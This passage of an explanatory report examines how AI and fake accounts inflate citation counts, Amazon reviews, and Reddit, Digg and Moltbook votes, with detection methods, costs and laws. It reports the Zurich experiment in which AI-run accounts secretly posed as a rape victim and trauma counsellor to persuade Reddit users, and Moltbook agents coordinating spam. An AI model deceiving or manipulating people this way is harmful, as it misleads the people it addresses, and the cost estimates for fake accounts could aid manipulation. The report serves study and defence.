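Two of the researchers who gained citations from the SSRN network denied any involvement. One said he had noticed abnormal citations in November 2025, closed his Google Scholar profile and asked the servers to retract the papers. He suspected that someone whose name was spelled the same way had impersonated him. The other asked SSRN to remove a paper that cited him heavily, and urged Baltes to ask SSRN which account had submitted it. Both an innocent researcher and a customer who feared exposure could plausibly have responded in these ways.

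The citations alone don't show whether the researcher who benefits paid for them, because a bought citation and a planted one look identical. A co-author may have paid, since a citation to a joint paper counts for everyone who wrote it, or the mill may have added the work as camouflage. Erdoğan and colleagues warn that appearing in one of their groups does not prove involvement, and Al-Sinani and Mitchell acknowledge that the main beneficiary of their suspect papers may have gained by accident.

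Liebel and Baltes also raise the possibility that a rival paid. Crude fakes don't show that a rival did, because mills sell them to willing customers too. But someone who wants to discredit a colleague would prefer a sudden jump in citations from obviously fake papers, while a customer wants citations that nobody will question.

Researchers' names have been misused before. Spinellis (2025) investigated articles that falsely listed real researchers as authors, and judged at least 48 of the 53 articles examined to be AI-generated. Retraction Watch's *‘Confusing and frankly, disturbing’* describes emails sent in another scientist's name to a university president, demanding action against a researcher at the university. The researcher called it a plot to smear him.

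Payment records and upload logs would be much better evidence than a citation graph, but only the mills and the platforms have them. Erdoğan and colleagues contacted several sellers but could not tell who ran the accounts, which all had invented names and profile pictures that looked AI-generated. A suspicious citation record therefore gives a university grounds to ask questions, but not to punish anyone.

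### How many invented authors there are

Early searches for AI-written papers looked for chatbot phrases that authors had failed to delete. In *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, Haider and colleagues (2024) searched for two stock ChatGPT phrases, including "as of my last knowledge update". They found 227 papers and judged that 139 of them used a chatbot without saying so. Of these, 89 were in journals outside the main academic indexes and 19 were in indexed journals. The search missed papers from which the phrases had been deleted, so it gave no estimate of the total. It also did not establish that the authors were invented.

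Names have since also helped identify invented authors. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked AI models to invent experts and found that the models kept choosing the same names. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose "Aris Thorne" 93 per cent of the time, and one of Anthropic's 2025 models chose "Elena Vasquez" about two-thirds of the time. Brzozowski and Chung then looked for such names on academic sites. Real people have these names too, so they also checked whether they could trace anyone with that name in the stated field and at the stated institution.

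The largest collection found was on Zenodo, CERN's open repository, which gives every upload a DOI, the permanent identifier that journals use for their articles. A search for two nonexistent journals returned 1,655 fabricated records. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, although the search had not used her name. The records carry publication dates between 2020 and 2023, but the agency that registers the DOIs logged 99 per cent of them in March and April 2026. An attacker who can set the publication date can make an invented researcher look established without waiting years. Readers can catch the backdating by checking the registration date, which the uploader cannot change.

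By May 2026 these records had not yet affected citation counts. The academic search engine Semantic Scholar had indexed none of them, and they did not appear in the lists of papers citing real works. On ResearchGate, the number of pages with the telltale surnames rose sharply from December 2025 and reached 62 in April 2026, while pages with comparable ordinary surnames stayed between 2 and 11 a month. These figures come from Google searches, so they are better evidence of a trend than of the total. The names are also becoming less useful for detection, because the newest Anthropic model in the study generated the name Elena Vasquez only 10 per cent of the time and a mill can always supply its own names.

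### Mistaken references and screening by preprint servers

Many false references are mistakes by real authors. AI models sometimes make up plausible titles, which end up in the bibliography if the author doesn't check them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in four large collections of papers. Even before ChatGPT, some references matched no known work because of typing errors and gaps in databases. Zhao and colleagues therefore counted only the excess over that earlier rate, and estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025.

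Most of the affected papers contained only a few invented references among many real ones, as careless use of AI would produce. Papers from citation mills instead cite a few beneficiaries many times. Their planted references usually point to works that exist, because customers want citations to actual papers. Software that checks whether each cited work exists can therefore miss a citation mill's papers, even though it can catch careless use of AI.

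Preprint servers do not reliably catch even mistakes. Zhao and colleagues estimate that arXiv's moderators missed 78.8 per cent of the invented references in submitted papers. SSRN had the highest rate of invented references among the four collections studied, at 1.91 per cent of all references in August 2025, compared with 0.39 per cent on arXiv.

arXiv has since become stricter. In May 2026, Research Information reported that authors who submit unchecked AI output face a one-year ban, after which a peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will. Invented references count as proof, and so do leftover comments from the AI model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers, according to CERN Courier (2026). Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, as Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome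 but unenforceable’* (2026) reported. A ban is a serious threat to a researcher with a career to protect. It means little to the operator of an invented author, who can escape it by whitewashing unless new accounts are hard to get.

On October 1, 2026, arXiv also limited each submitter to two new papers a month. In *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?*, Hahnel (2026) notes that arXiv called this a stopgap while it adapts its moderation. Gault (2026) reported that submissions had doubled in two years and that moderators were struggling to keep up. arXiv still received 42,000 new papers that October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Under such a limit, someone would need 414 accounts to upload 1,655 papers in two months, which is roughly the pace of the Zenodo network. Getting that many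 accounts would be hard on arXiv, which in January 2026 stopped accepting an institutional email address as sufficient qualification for a new submitter, but fairly easy on a site that lets anyone register.

Restricting whole types of paper is a less precise measure. arXiv had earlier stopped accepting computer-science review articles that had not passed peer review, because so many were AI-generated. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Antoniak, 2026) found that AI-generated text was more common in reviews than in other papers, but estimated that AI-generated papers of other types outnumbered AI-generated reviews by almost six to one. Many of those other papers may be honest research that an AI model helped to write.

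By contrast, the biology and medicine servers bioRxiv and medRxiv require each author to be a verifiable human affiliated with an organisation that the servers can contact about misconduct. Their policy, described in openRxiv's *How we’re approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026), allows authors to use AI. Large numbers of fabricated references can lead to further review, and staff make the final decision. Contacting the universities would have exposed the invented authors on SSRN, whatever the quality of their papers. openRxiv does not explain how it verifies authors, and says its servers have not yet seen the flood of submissions that others have.

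ResearchGate's checks are easier to pass. It required at least one listed author of Al-Sinani and Mitchell's test paper to match a verified profile, so they passed by adding an invented author with the uploader's surname. Brzozowski and Chung found a ResearchGate profile, verified by institutional email, that listed 35 papers on subjects from oil refining to medical imaging. Several of the papers included typical AI-invented names among their authors. Users may also be inflating ResearchGate's own scores. Nature Index's *Does ResearchGate have a growing credibility problem?* (2025) reported a librarian's allegation that some users work together to raise the number of reads and recommendations their papers get. ResearchGate did not respond to Nature Index's request for comment.

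As long as Google Scholar counts citations from lightly moderated sites, stricter rules on arXiv will mainly push mills to other sites. Richardson told Retraction Watch in 2025 that Google Scholar had made clear it did not intend to fix the problem.

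## AI-written reviews and star ratings on Amazon

Unlike Google Scholar, Amazon checks many of the records it counts, though only for whether the reviewer bought the product. To pass this check, a fake review needs a purchase as well as text, and AI makes only the text easier to produce.

### Ratings, rankings and the "Verified Purchase" badge

In its star ratings, Amazon gives more weight to newer reviews and to reviews from confirmed buyers, rather than taking a simple average. It does not publish the weights, so outsiders cannot calculate exactly how many false ratings would move a product's score.

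Reviews also affect where a product appears in search results. *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024) models a product's search position as depending on its sales and reviews over the previous two weeks. A few fake reviews can therefore bring in real buyers, whose purchases and reviews then help keep the product near the top.

Amazon also shows shoppers a short AI summary of what reviewers mention most. *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* reports that these summaries give fake reviews too much prominence because of how the software extracts keywords and how fake reviews are worded. After the summaries appeared, products more likely to have fake reviews rose by around 20 per cent in sales rank, while products sold by Amazon itself, which are harder to manipulate, fell by around 10 per cent. AI agents that read reviews for shoppers may be vulnerable to the same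 problem.

According to Amazon's *Behind the scenes*, a "Verified Purchase" badge means the company has confirmed that the reviewer bought the item on Amazon and paid a price available to most shoppers. The badge does not show whether someone reimbursed the reviewer, whether the reviewer used the product, or who wrote the review.

In *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022) monitored the private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. In 2020 they found about 23 groups on a typical day, averaging 16,000 members and 568 requests for reviews per group. A member buys the product, posts a five-star review and gets a refund from the seller through PayPal. Some sellers add a commission, which Gandhi and colleagues put at about $5 to $10.

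Suppose a seller spends $8 to make and deliver a $25 product, and the platform keeps $4 of the price. If the seller refunds the full $25 in exchange for a review, the seller loses the $4 and the $8, so the review costs $12 before any commission or payment fees. Raising a plain average of 3.8 from ten ratings to 4.5 takes 14 false five-star ratings, which would cost $168.

Attacking a rival this way costs more, because the attacker pays the full $25 and the rival keeps the proceeds. He et al. saw sellers buying only positive reviews.

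### Whether readers and AI models can spot AI-written reviews

Reading the reviews closely does little to make up for the badge's limits. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies using 50 reviews of home and kitchen products. Half came from a public collection of Amazon reviews. OpenAI's o1 model wrote the other half and was told to vary the length, keep the tone casual and include some spelling mistakes.

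In the first study, 288 adults in the United Kingdom judged whether each review was real or AI-generated. They were right 50.8 per cent of the time, about the same as chance. They correctly identified 65.8 per cent of the human reviews and 35.8 per cent of the AI-written ones, which means they called about two-thirds of the reviews real whoever had written them. Participants who felt more confident were not significantly more accurate.

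The second study gave the same task to seven leading AI models, which scored between 35.6 and 50 per cent. Overall, the models caught only about 9 per cent of the AI-written reviews. Grok-3 classified every review as real. The o1 model judged each of its own 25 reviews three times and identified a fake in one of the 75 attempts.

The third study examined which features misled people and the models. People were suspicious of praise, so they caught fake positive reviews more often than fake negative ones, but they also rejected more of the genuine positive ones. The models tended to treat long, detailed reviews as genuine, which made them more accurate on long human reviews and less accurate on long AI-written ones.

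These results come from only 25 reviews written by one AI model, in one product category. Meng and colleagues also assumed that the Amazon reviews were authentic, although sellers may have bought some of them. The seven models date from early 2025, and newer ones might do better.

Software built to detect AI-generated text may also do better than a general-purpose model. *A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) tested a detector on reviews by Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose writing was not in its training data, and concluded that the detector would be useful to shopping sites. But short reviews are a particular problem. ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* describes research by Balázs Kovács of Yale, who found that people couldn't distinguish AI-written reviews from human ones and that short texts could fool some detectors.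 The Amazon reviews that Meng and colleagues sampled averaged 30 words.

### How many reviews are AI-written, and how many are fake

Pangram, which sells AI-detection software, ran its detector on 30,000 front-page reviews of 500 Amazon bestsellers. Spero (2025), in *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*, reports that the detector flagged 909 of them as AI-generated, but gives no error rate for this sample. If the detector wrongly flagged 1 per cent of human reviews, almost 300 of the 909 would be false alarms.

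Of the flagged reviews, 93 per cent had the "Verified Purchase" badge, so the badge doesn't guarantee that a person wrote the review. Spero does not say how many of the human reviews had it. If that share was also about 93 per cent, readers could not use the badge to judge whether AI wrote a review. The flagged reviews were also more likely to give five stars (74 per cent, compared with 59 per cent of human reviews).

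An AI-written review can be honest. A buyer may describe a real experience and ask a model to tidy the wording, and ABC News reports that some people do this because English is not their first language. Amazon and Trustpilot, a site for reviews of businesses, allow this if the experience is genuine, but Yelp requires reviewers to write their own text. Many fake reviews involve no AI, including those that people wrote for refunds in 2020.

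ABC News reports that another detection company, the Transparency Company, examined 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services in 2024. The company judged nearly 14 per cent, or about 10 million, likely to be fake, and 2.3 million to be at least partly AI-generated. Even if all 2.3 million were fake, they would make up less than a quarter of the suspected fakes.

Estimates of fake reviews on Amazon differ widely. Amazon says that over 99 per cent of the products its customers view have only authentic reviews, and that it blocked more than 250 million suspected fake reviews in 2023. *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about one in eight verified five-star reviews in a 2023 collection belonged to patterns that strongly suggest organised recruitment. Some reviews within those patterns may be honest, and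 Amazon's figure gives more weight to popular products. Even so, the two estimates are hard to reconcile, and Amazon doesn't explain how it calculated its figure.

The best evidence that AI has changed what people post comes from Trustpilot, which also distinguishes verified from unverified reviews. In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) analysed 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024. They compared verified and unverified reviews of the same companies shortly before and after OpenAI cut its prices or released a model. For example, if the average rating fell by 0.05 stars in unverified reviews and 0.02 in verified reviews after a release, they would attribute the 0.03-star difference to the release.

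In the week after these events, unverified reviews became more negative than verified ones, with more one-star and fewer five-star ratings. New models accounted for most of the effect, and price cuts for little of it. Lerman and colleagues suggest that businesses were using AI to attack competitors. Trustpilot's filters may also have removed fake praise more effectively than fake complaints, and some dissatisfied customers may have used the new models to write honest complaints. The method measures only changes around particular dates, so it cannot show how many reviews overall are written by AI.

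Attacks on rivals would make economic sense on Trustpilot, where an unverified complaint takes only an account and a few sentences.

### Harm to shoppers and honest sellers

Most of the evidence of harm concerns reviews that people wrote before ChatGPT existed. Gandhi and colleagues studied about 1,500 products whose sellers recruited reviewers on Facebook between October 2019 and June 2020. They estimated that, on average, 47 per cent of a product's five-star reviews were fake and that fake reviews raised its rating by 0.7 stars.

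In a July 2023 survey, 401 people each looked at ten Amazon product pages and estimated the chance that the seller had bought reviews. The average estimate was 42 per cent for products that had bought reviews and 39 per cent for products that had not. In a second survey, 100 people could also read some of the reviews, but their average estimates were almost identical for the two groups of products.

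The main survey has two weaknesses. Gandhi and colleagues randomly changed the ratings and review counts on the pages, so participants could not use the real figures as clues. The payments also did not reward honest estimates. An answer of x per cent earned x cents if the seller had bought reviews and 100 − x cents if the seller had not. Someone who believed the chance was 40 per cent could expect 52 cents from answering 40, but 60 cents from answering 0. The averages may therefore misstate what shoppers believe.

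Gandhi and colleagues used the answers in a model of how shoppers interpret ratings. They define a product's quality, q, as the chance that a genuine reviewer has a five-star experience with it. They estimated an average quality of 0.41 for products with bought reviews and 0.64 for the others. If a share θ of a product's reviews is fake, the expected share of positive reviews is

θ + (1 − θ)q.

Survey respondents guessed, on average, that 38 per cent of a manipulated product's reviews are fake. At that rate, a product with a quality of 0.41 would have 63 per cent positive reviews (0.38 + 0.62 × 0.41) and would look almost exactly like an average honest product.

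A suspicious shopper will discount the rating. Suppose 63 per cent of a product's reviews are positive, but the shopper thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its true quality is 0.41 rather than 0.63. The shopper then expects a quality of 0.4 × 0.41 + 0.6 × 0.63, or about 0.54. That is still too high for a manipulated product, a problem Gandhi and colleagues call misinformation, and too low for an honest product with the same rating, a problem they call mistrust.

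They used weekly sales, prices and ratings to estimate how strongly shoppers respond to price and expected quality, and then simulated the same market without fake reviews or mistrust. The 2024 draft puts the average consumer's loss at $0.24 in its overview and $0.15 in its results, both at most about 1 per cent of the median price. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets* reports updated results from 2025, in which fake reviews raise dishonest sellers' unit sales by 27.2 per cent and reduce honest sellers' by 4.4 per cent. Misinformation causes most of the loss to shoppers. Mistrust also leads to bad purchases, but sellers who can't rely on their ratings have to compete on price, and the lower prices largely offset the harm.

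*The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, by Akesson and colleagues, found a much larger loss in an experiment. In it, 10,000 people in the United Kingdom chose among five equally priced products of differing quality. Gandhi and colleagues report the loss as $0.12 for every dollar spent. The experiment measured only the direct effect of misleading reviews, whereas the market simulation also includes lower prices on honest products.

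Amazon has mixed incentives to remove fake reviews. Gandhi and colleagues found in their 2024 draft that Amazon's revenue was slightly higher with fake reviews than without them. In the version published in 2025, they concluded that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform. But UCLA Anderson Review reports that quietly removing them is the most costly policy for Amazon in the short run, since it loses the inflated sales without gaining any trust from shoppers.

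### Finding the reviewers that products share

He and colleagues looked for products whose sellers buy reviews, rather than judging each review separately. They linked two products whenever the same person had reviewed both. Ordinary products draw reviewers from millions of customers, so two of them rarely share many reviewers. Sellers who recruit reviewers on Facebook depend on a much smaller pool. If 500 sellers each want 40 reviews and only 1,000 people are willing to write them, each person has to write 20 on average.

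One sign of such a pool is a high clustering coefficient. A product's coefficient is the share of pairs among its linked products that are also linked to each other. If a product is linked to four others, those four form six pairs. If five of those pairs share reviewers, the coefficient is 5/6, or about 0.83.

He and colleagues trained software on each type of evidence and tested it on products that it had not seen.

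| Evidence | Overall accuracy | Review-buying products caught | Honest products wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer network | 82.1% | 79.7% | 16.1% |
| Timing, ratings and other metadata | 81.1% | 74.8% | 14.2% |
| Review text | 77.0% | 55.9% | 7.1% |
| Images | 59.9% | 34.3% | 20.8% |
| All combined | 86.0% | 83.2% | 11.9% |

The network was only slightly more accurate than metadata, but it is much harder to disguise. AI can reword 20,000 reviews at almost no cost. To stop the same reviewers appearing on many products, the 500 sellers would need 20,000 accounts that each buy something, take delivery and write one review. AI agents might eventually run the accounts, but they would still need payment methods and addresses. Amazon can also check for ties between accounts and for unusual sign-in activity, neither of which outsiders can see.

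False alarms are a serious problem for any automatic penalty. Sellers had bought reviews for about four in ten products in the test. If they had done so for only 50 products in 1,000, the network method would catch about 40 of them and wrongly flag about 153 others. He and colleagues also warn that if Amazon banned every flagged seller, people could buy fake reviews for a competitor to get it banned. They recommend moving suspected products down the search results instead, though a rival could try to trigger that penalty too.

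More recent studies support the use of networks. Overgoor and colleagues used only public data and identified 92.2 per cent of the reviewers they had independently observed being recruited. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 were for products that also appeared in Facebook recruitment groups. Regulators and journalists could therefore check a platform's claims without its private records.

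In *TH-GNN*, Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026) tested software for detecting AI agents that post fluent reviews and plausible ratings to manipulate recommendations. The software analyzes text together with reviewer networks and timing. Its F1 score, which balances the share of fakes caught against the share of alarms that are correct, averaged 0.87 out of 1 across several types of attack. On one type of AI-agent attack, it beat the best text-only detector by 10.9 percentage points.

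### Laws against fake reviews

The US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) rule against fake reviews took effect in October 2024. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*, the rule bans reviews that are fake or misrepresent the reviewer's experience, undisclosed reviews by company insiders, and the suppression of negative reviews. It also bans incentives that depend on a review's content, including the refunds offered on Facebook. The rule doesn't forbid a real customer from using AI to describe a real experience, although Spero calls AI-generated reviews illegal in themselves.

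The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying it would add about $53 to the expected cost of each fake review, far more than the $12 in the earlier example. Sellers have less to fear if they are abroad or if the FTC rarely brings cases.

Enforcement began slowly. On December 22, 2025, the FTC sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies, according to Crowell's *Keeping it Real* (2025). Inside Privacy's *Consumer Reviews Rule* reports that the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service and its owner on May 11, 2026, seeking civil penalties under the rule and other laws. Minnesota filed a similar lawsuit at the same time, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*.

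In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of enabling customers to produce hundreds and perhaps thousands of reviews for businesses such as garage-door repairers. DLA Piper (2025) reports that the FTC has since reopened the settled case on its own initiative and withdrawn its order against Rytr, a step the law firm calls exceptionally rare.

According to ABC News, the US rule's penalties do not apply to sites that host fake reviews, because US law does not generally make them liable for what others post. The United Kingdom's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, whose consumer provisions took effect in April 2025, bans submitting or commissioning fake reviews and also requires businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps against fake ones. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine offenders up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover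 without first going to court. In June 2025, after an investigation that began under older law, Amazon gave the authority formal undertakings to strengthen its systems against fake reviews and to penalise sellers and reviewers who break the rules.

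## Votes and karma on Reddit, Digg and Moltbook

Votes are easier to fake than papers or product reviews because a vote requires no text or purchase. Reddit, a discussion site divided into communities called subreddits, turns votes into two reputation scores. Each post and comment has a score that affects how prominently Reddit displays it, and each user has karma, a running total that affects where they may post. Accounts on Digg and on Moltbook, a network for AI agents, can also vote on what others post.

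### How votes become rank and karma

Reddit ranks posts by both score and age. If two posts have a score of 8, the newer one appears higher, as *What Is Reddit?* explains, so a post needs an ever-higher score to stay at the top. Comments with the highest scores appear first by default. False votes are therefore most useful soon after someone posts, before many real users have voted. They can also attract real votes. *Form Without Function*, a study of Moltbook by Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), cites a randomised experiment from 2013 in which a single upvote made further upvotes 32 per cent more likely.

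Reddit karma rises with the votes on a user's posts and comments, but not one for one. According to Android Authority, Reddit calculates it with its own formula and also counts awards from other users. Many subreddits block posts and comments from accounts with too little karma, to keep out spammers and trolls. A common threshold is 50, according to Deborah Writes' *How to get Reddit karma quickly*, a blogger's guide for new users.

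### AI-run accounts on r/changemyview

On the subreddit r/changemyview, which has almost 4 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users can award a "delta" to the author of a reply that changes their mind. Without telling members or moderators, a team from the University of Zurich used AI-run accounts there from November 2024 to March 2025 to find out how often AI-written comments would earn deltas.

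The team described its method in a draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Software randomly assigned each suitable new post to one of three treatments. In the "generic" treatment, AI models saw only the post. In the "personalization" treatment, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the third, the replies came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. The software generated 16 candidate replies for each post, and a model picked the best through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked each comment for harmful content.

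Personalised comments earned deltas 18 per cent of the time, generic ones 17 per cent and those from the specially trained model 9 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for human comments. The accounts also collected over 10,000 comment karma, and the team reported that no member suggested AI had written the accounts' comments.

Reddit's own systems detected more than its users did. Ho (2025) reported in the *Washington Post* that the team launched 34 accounts and that Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks. A shadow ban hides an account's posts from everyone else without notifying the account holder. If the 13 accounts that remained active earned nearly all the karma, they averaged about 770 each, more than 15 times the common threshold for posting.

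Many comments relied on invented personal histories. According to the moderators' statement, as described in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit had allowed the moderators to release, and found that 43 per cent made a first-person claim to some identity. Only 4 per cent cited formal credentials, but 65 per cent appealed to personal experience, which other members have almost no way to check.

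The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after they had collected the data, and the moderators told the members on April 26. The researchers apologised for breaking the subreddit's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking it. They had falsely told the AI models that the users had given informed consent, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning but judged the risks minimal and saw no reason to suppress the findings. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The university then said that the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

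The study has not been published, and nobody has reconciled the figures in circulation. The draft covers comments on 1,061 posts, The Decoder reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, and the archive that Jaidka and Ahmed analysed covers 1,515 discussions. By The Decoder's figures, 7.7 per cent of comments earned a delta, well below the draft's two highest rates. This is possibly because The Decoder's larger count includes follow-up replies and comments on posts that the draft left out.

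The comparison with human commenters is also uncertain. The team excluded posts that users later deleted, leaving 478 of the 1,061. If people were more likely to delete a post when no reply had convinced them, excluding those posts would have raised the AI success rate. The draft doesn't explain whether the human figure also excludes deleted posts. Outsiders can't recalculate the three rates from the archive because it doesn't show which treatment produced each comment. It is much more certain that AI-run accounts can earn karma and deltas from real people, since the comments themselves are public.

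The draft does not report that the accounts voted for one another. Real people apparently gave them karma and deltas for comments they thought a person had written, so a check for false votes would have found nothing wrong. A delta requires a real person's agreement, which is normally the hardest thing for an attacker to obtain. The scores reflected how persuasive the comments were, but not whether the stories in them were true.

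### Digg's relaunch

Digg, a news site where users vote on links, launched a new version in beta and closed it in March 2026. Its notice, *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next*, described an "unprecedented bot problem". Spammers had noticed that Google still gave weight to links from Digg, and automated accounts arrived within hours of the launch. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own and outside vendors' tools, but concluded it could no longer trust its votes, comments and engagement figures. Chief executive Justin Mezzell wrote that the problem hit Digg harder than other sites because "trust is the product", 9to5Mac reported.

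The spammers wanted to use one reputation score, Digg's standing with Google, to inflate another, the search ranking of the pages they linked to. Digg had built up that good standing over years, so its new site became a target before it had many users.

Digg published no estimate of how many votes were false, and it had problems besides bots. In its notice, Digg also mentioned the difficulty of finding a product that people want, and Slashdot reported on March 13 that the site had struggled to gain traction. These problems gave Digg a reason to emphasise bots. The notice is good evidence that Digg could not keep automated accounts out, but weaker evidence that they caused the closure. Digg said it would rebuild.

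### Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a Reddit-style site for AI agents. Agents typically reached it through OpenClaw, open-source software that runs an agent on its owner's computer. By default, OpenClaw works through a checklist every 30 minutes, and Moltbook supplied instructions for that checklist, such as reading the feed and commenting on posts. Registering an agent took a single request to Moltbook's server, and a person then confirmed the registration by email and a post on X.

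On January 31, the security company Wiz told Moltbook that anyone could read and change its database. The site advertised 1.5 million agents, but Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database listed about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Nothing limited how many agents a person could register, and people could post as agents themselves. Wiz demonstrated the flaw by editing a live post and warned that the flaw also put the site's votes and karma in doubt. Moltbook fixed the problem within hours.

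Most agents registered on Moltbook did little or nothing. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found about 185,000 active agents, roughly an eighth of the number Moltbook had advertised. Some of the active agents clearly worked together. According to *Agents in the Wild* (2026), agents using 136 names posted an identical block of code for minting a cryptocurrency token 2,411 times, and the same few families of agents kept appearing in different kinds of manipulation.

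Karma on Moltbook also bore little relation to what agents did. Zerhoudi and colleagues analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days. The agent with the most karma had about 235,000 points but only four posts. No post in the collection had more than 7,858 upvotes, so four posts could account for at most 31,432 points. If karma simply added up votes, the agent's comments would have had to earn the other 200,000 or so, nearly a quarter of all upvotes on comments across the site. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that someone assigned the karma from outside, but they don't identify who did it or how. The open database would have made this possible.

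Even without interference, the votes would have provided little information. Moltbook's instructions encouraged agents to upvote good posts, but the agents largely ignored this advice until it became an explicit step in the checklist. About 97 per cent of comments received no upvotes. Agents could post nonsense with little risk of being downvoted, since downvotes on posts amounted to 0.6 per cent of upvotes, whereas on Reddit they typically make up 10 to 20 per cent of all votes.

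*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It reports a correlation of 0.43 between an agent's karma and its number of followers, and interprets karma as a robust sign of trust among agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues measured the same correlation at 0.001. A few extreme accounts can greatly change a correlation, and Wiz found one with 502,223 karma and 18 followers, so the two results may reflect different samples. But even the higher figure is weak evidence of trust. An owner with many agents can have them follow one another as easily as upvote one another, and a prominent agent would probably attract both followers and votes whether or not it was reliable.

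High karma was the strongest predictor that an agent's posts would get a response, while newcomers with no karma went largely unnoticed. Anyone who could inflate an agent's karma might therefore have gained an audience of other agents, some of which could act on what they read.

Meta announced on March 10, 2026 that it was buying Moltbook, and existing customers could keep using the site temporarily (Associated Press, *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook*, 2026). De Marzo and colleagues' paper, revised in October, covers over 4 million posts, three times as many as Zerhoudi and colleagues had collected by March 9, so agents probably kept posting for some time.

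The Decoder reported that Vishal Shah, a Meta executive, praised Moltbook for creating a registry in which agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". Such a registry could help someone find an agent's owner, but it doesn't make the agent's supporters independent. One owner's 88 agents can still cast 88 votes unless the site counts votes by owner.

### The price of 100 votes

Many platforms try to limit fake accounts by texting a code to each new user's phone. Vendors with large stocks of SIM cards sell access to numbers that can receive these codes. The University of Cambridge study *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of these verifications for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

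The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025) reports average prices for several platforms. An account can normally vote only once on an item, so 100 votes require 100 accounts.

| Platform | Price per verification | Price for 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | $0.08 | $8 |
| X, Instagram | $0.10 | $10 |
| TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 | $11 |
| Amazon | $0.12 | $12 |

Verifications cost more for WhatsApp and Telegram, which can show users' phone numbers to others. The typical price across the market is around 50 cents, according to the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index. Jon Roozenbeek, who helped create the index, called the costs "absolutely trivial", The Jerusalem Post reported.

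These prices cover only the verification, and a platform may still block the account. Suppose each verification costs p dollars, a share s of the accounts survive long enough to vote, and each survivor votes on v different items. The average cost of 100 votes is then

100p/(s × v).

Of the 34 Zurich accounts, 13 survived the first two weeks, so s was about 0.38. If p is $0.10 and each surviving account votes once, 100 votes would cost about $26. If each surviving account voted on 20 items, 100 votes would cost about $1.30. Internet addresses and the labour of running the accounts would add to these costs.

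Sellers of ready-made engagement seem to reuse their accounts heavily. According to a NATO-affiliated research centre's report for 2022/2023, quoted on the index's website, €10 bought 10,000 likes or 200 comments. At that rate, 100 likes cost €0.10, about the price of one new account. Comments cost 50 times as much as likes, but generative AI should narrow that gap.

In the earlier example, an Amazon seller spent $12 on a single review by refunding the buyer, which is the price of 100 verified Amazon accounts. Requiring a purchase therefore protects a score far better than requiring a phone number.

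### Countermeasures and their burden on users

Reddit removes about 100,000 bot accounts a day, according to MediaPost. If verifying each account cost 10 cents, replacing them all would cost about $10,000 a day. That is a small expense when split among many spammers, so removals work mainly by stopping accounts before they gain much karma or cast many votes.

On March 25, 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced further measures in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", as PPC Land (2026) reported. Accounts that use permitted automation get an [App] label, which Reddit began to show on profiles on March 31, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Reddit also promised better tools for reporting suspected bots. The labels help readers recognise software whose developers disclose it, but someone running accounts like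 the Zurich team's would have no reason to ask for one.

Reddit also asks some accounts to prove that a person is behind them. According to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*, the checks are rare, apply only to accounts that show signs of automation, and at first rely on Face ID and passkeys (login keys stored on a user's device). Reddit may restrict accounts that fail.

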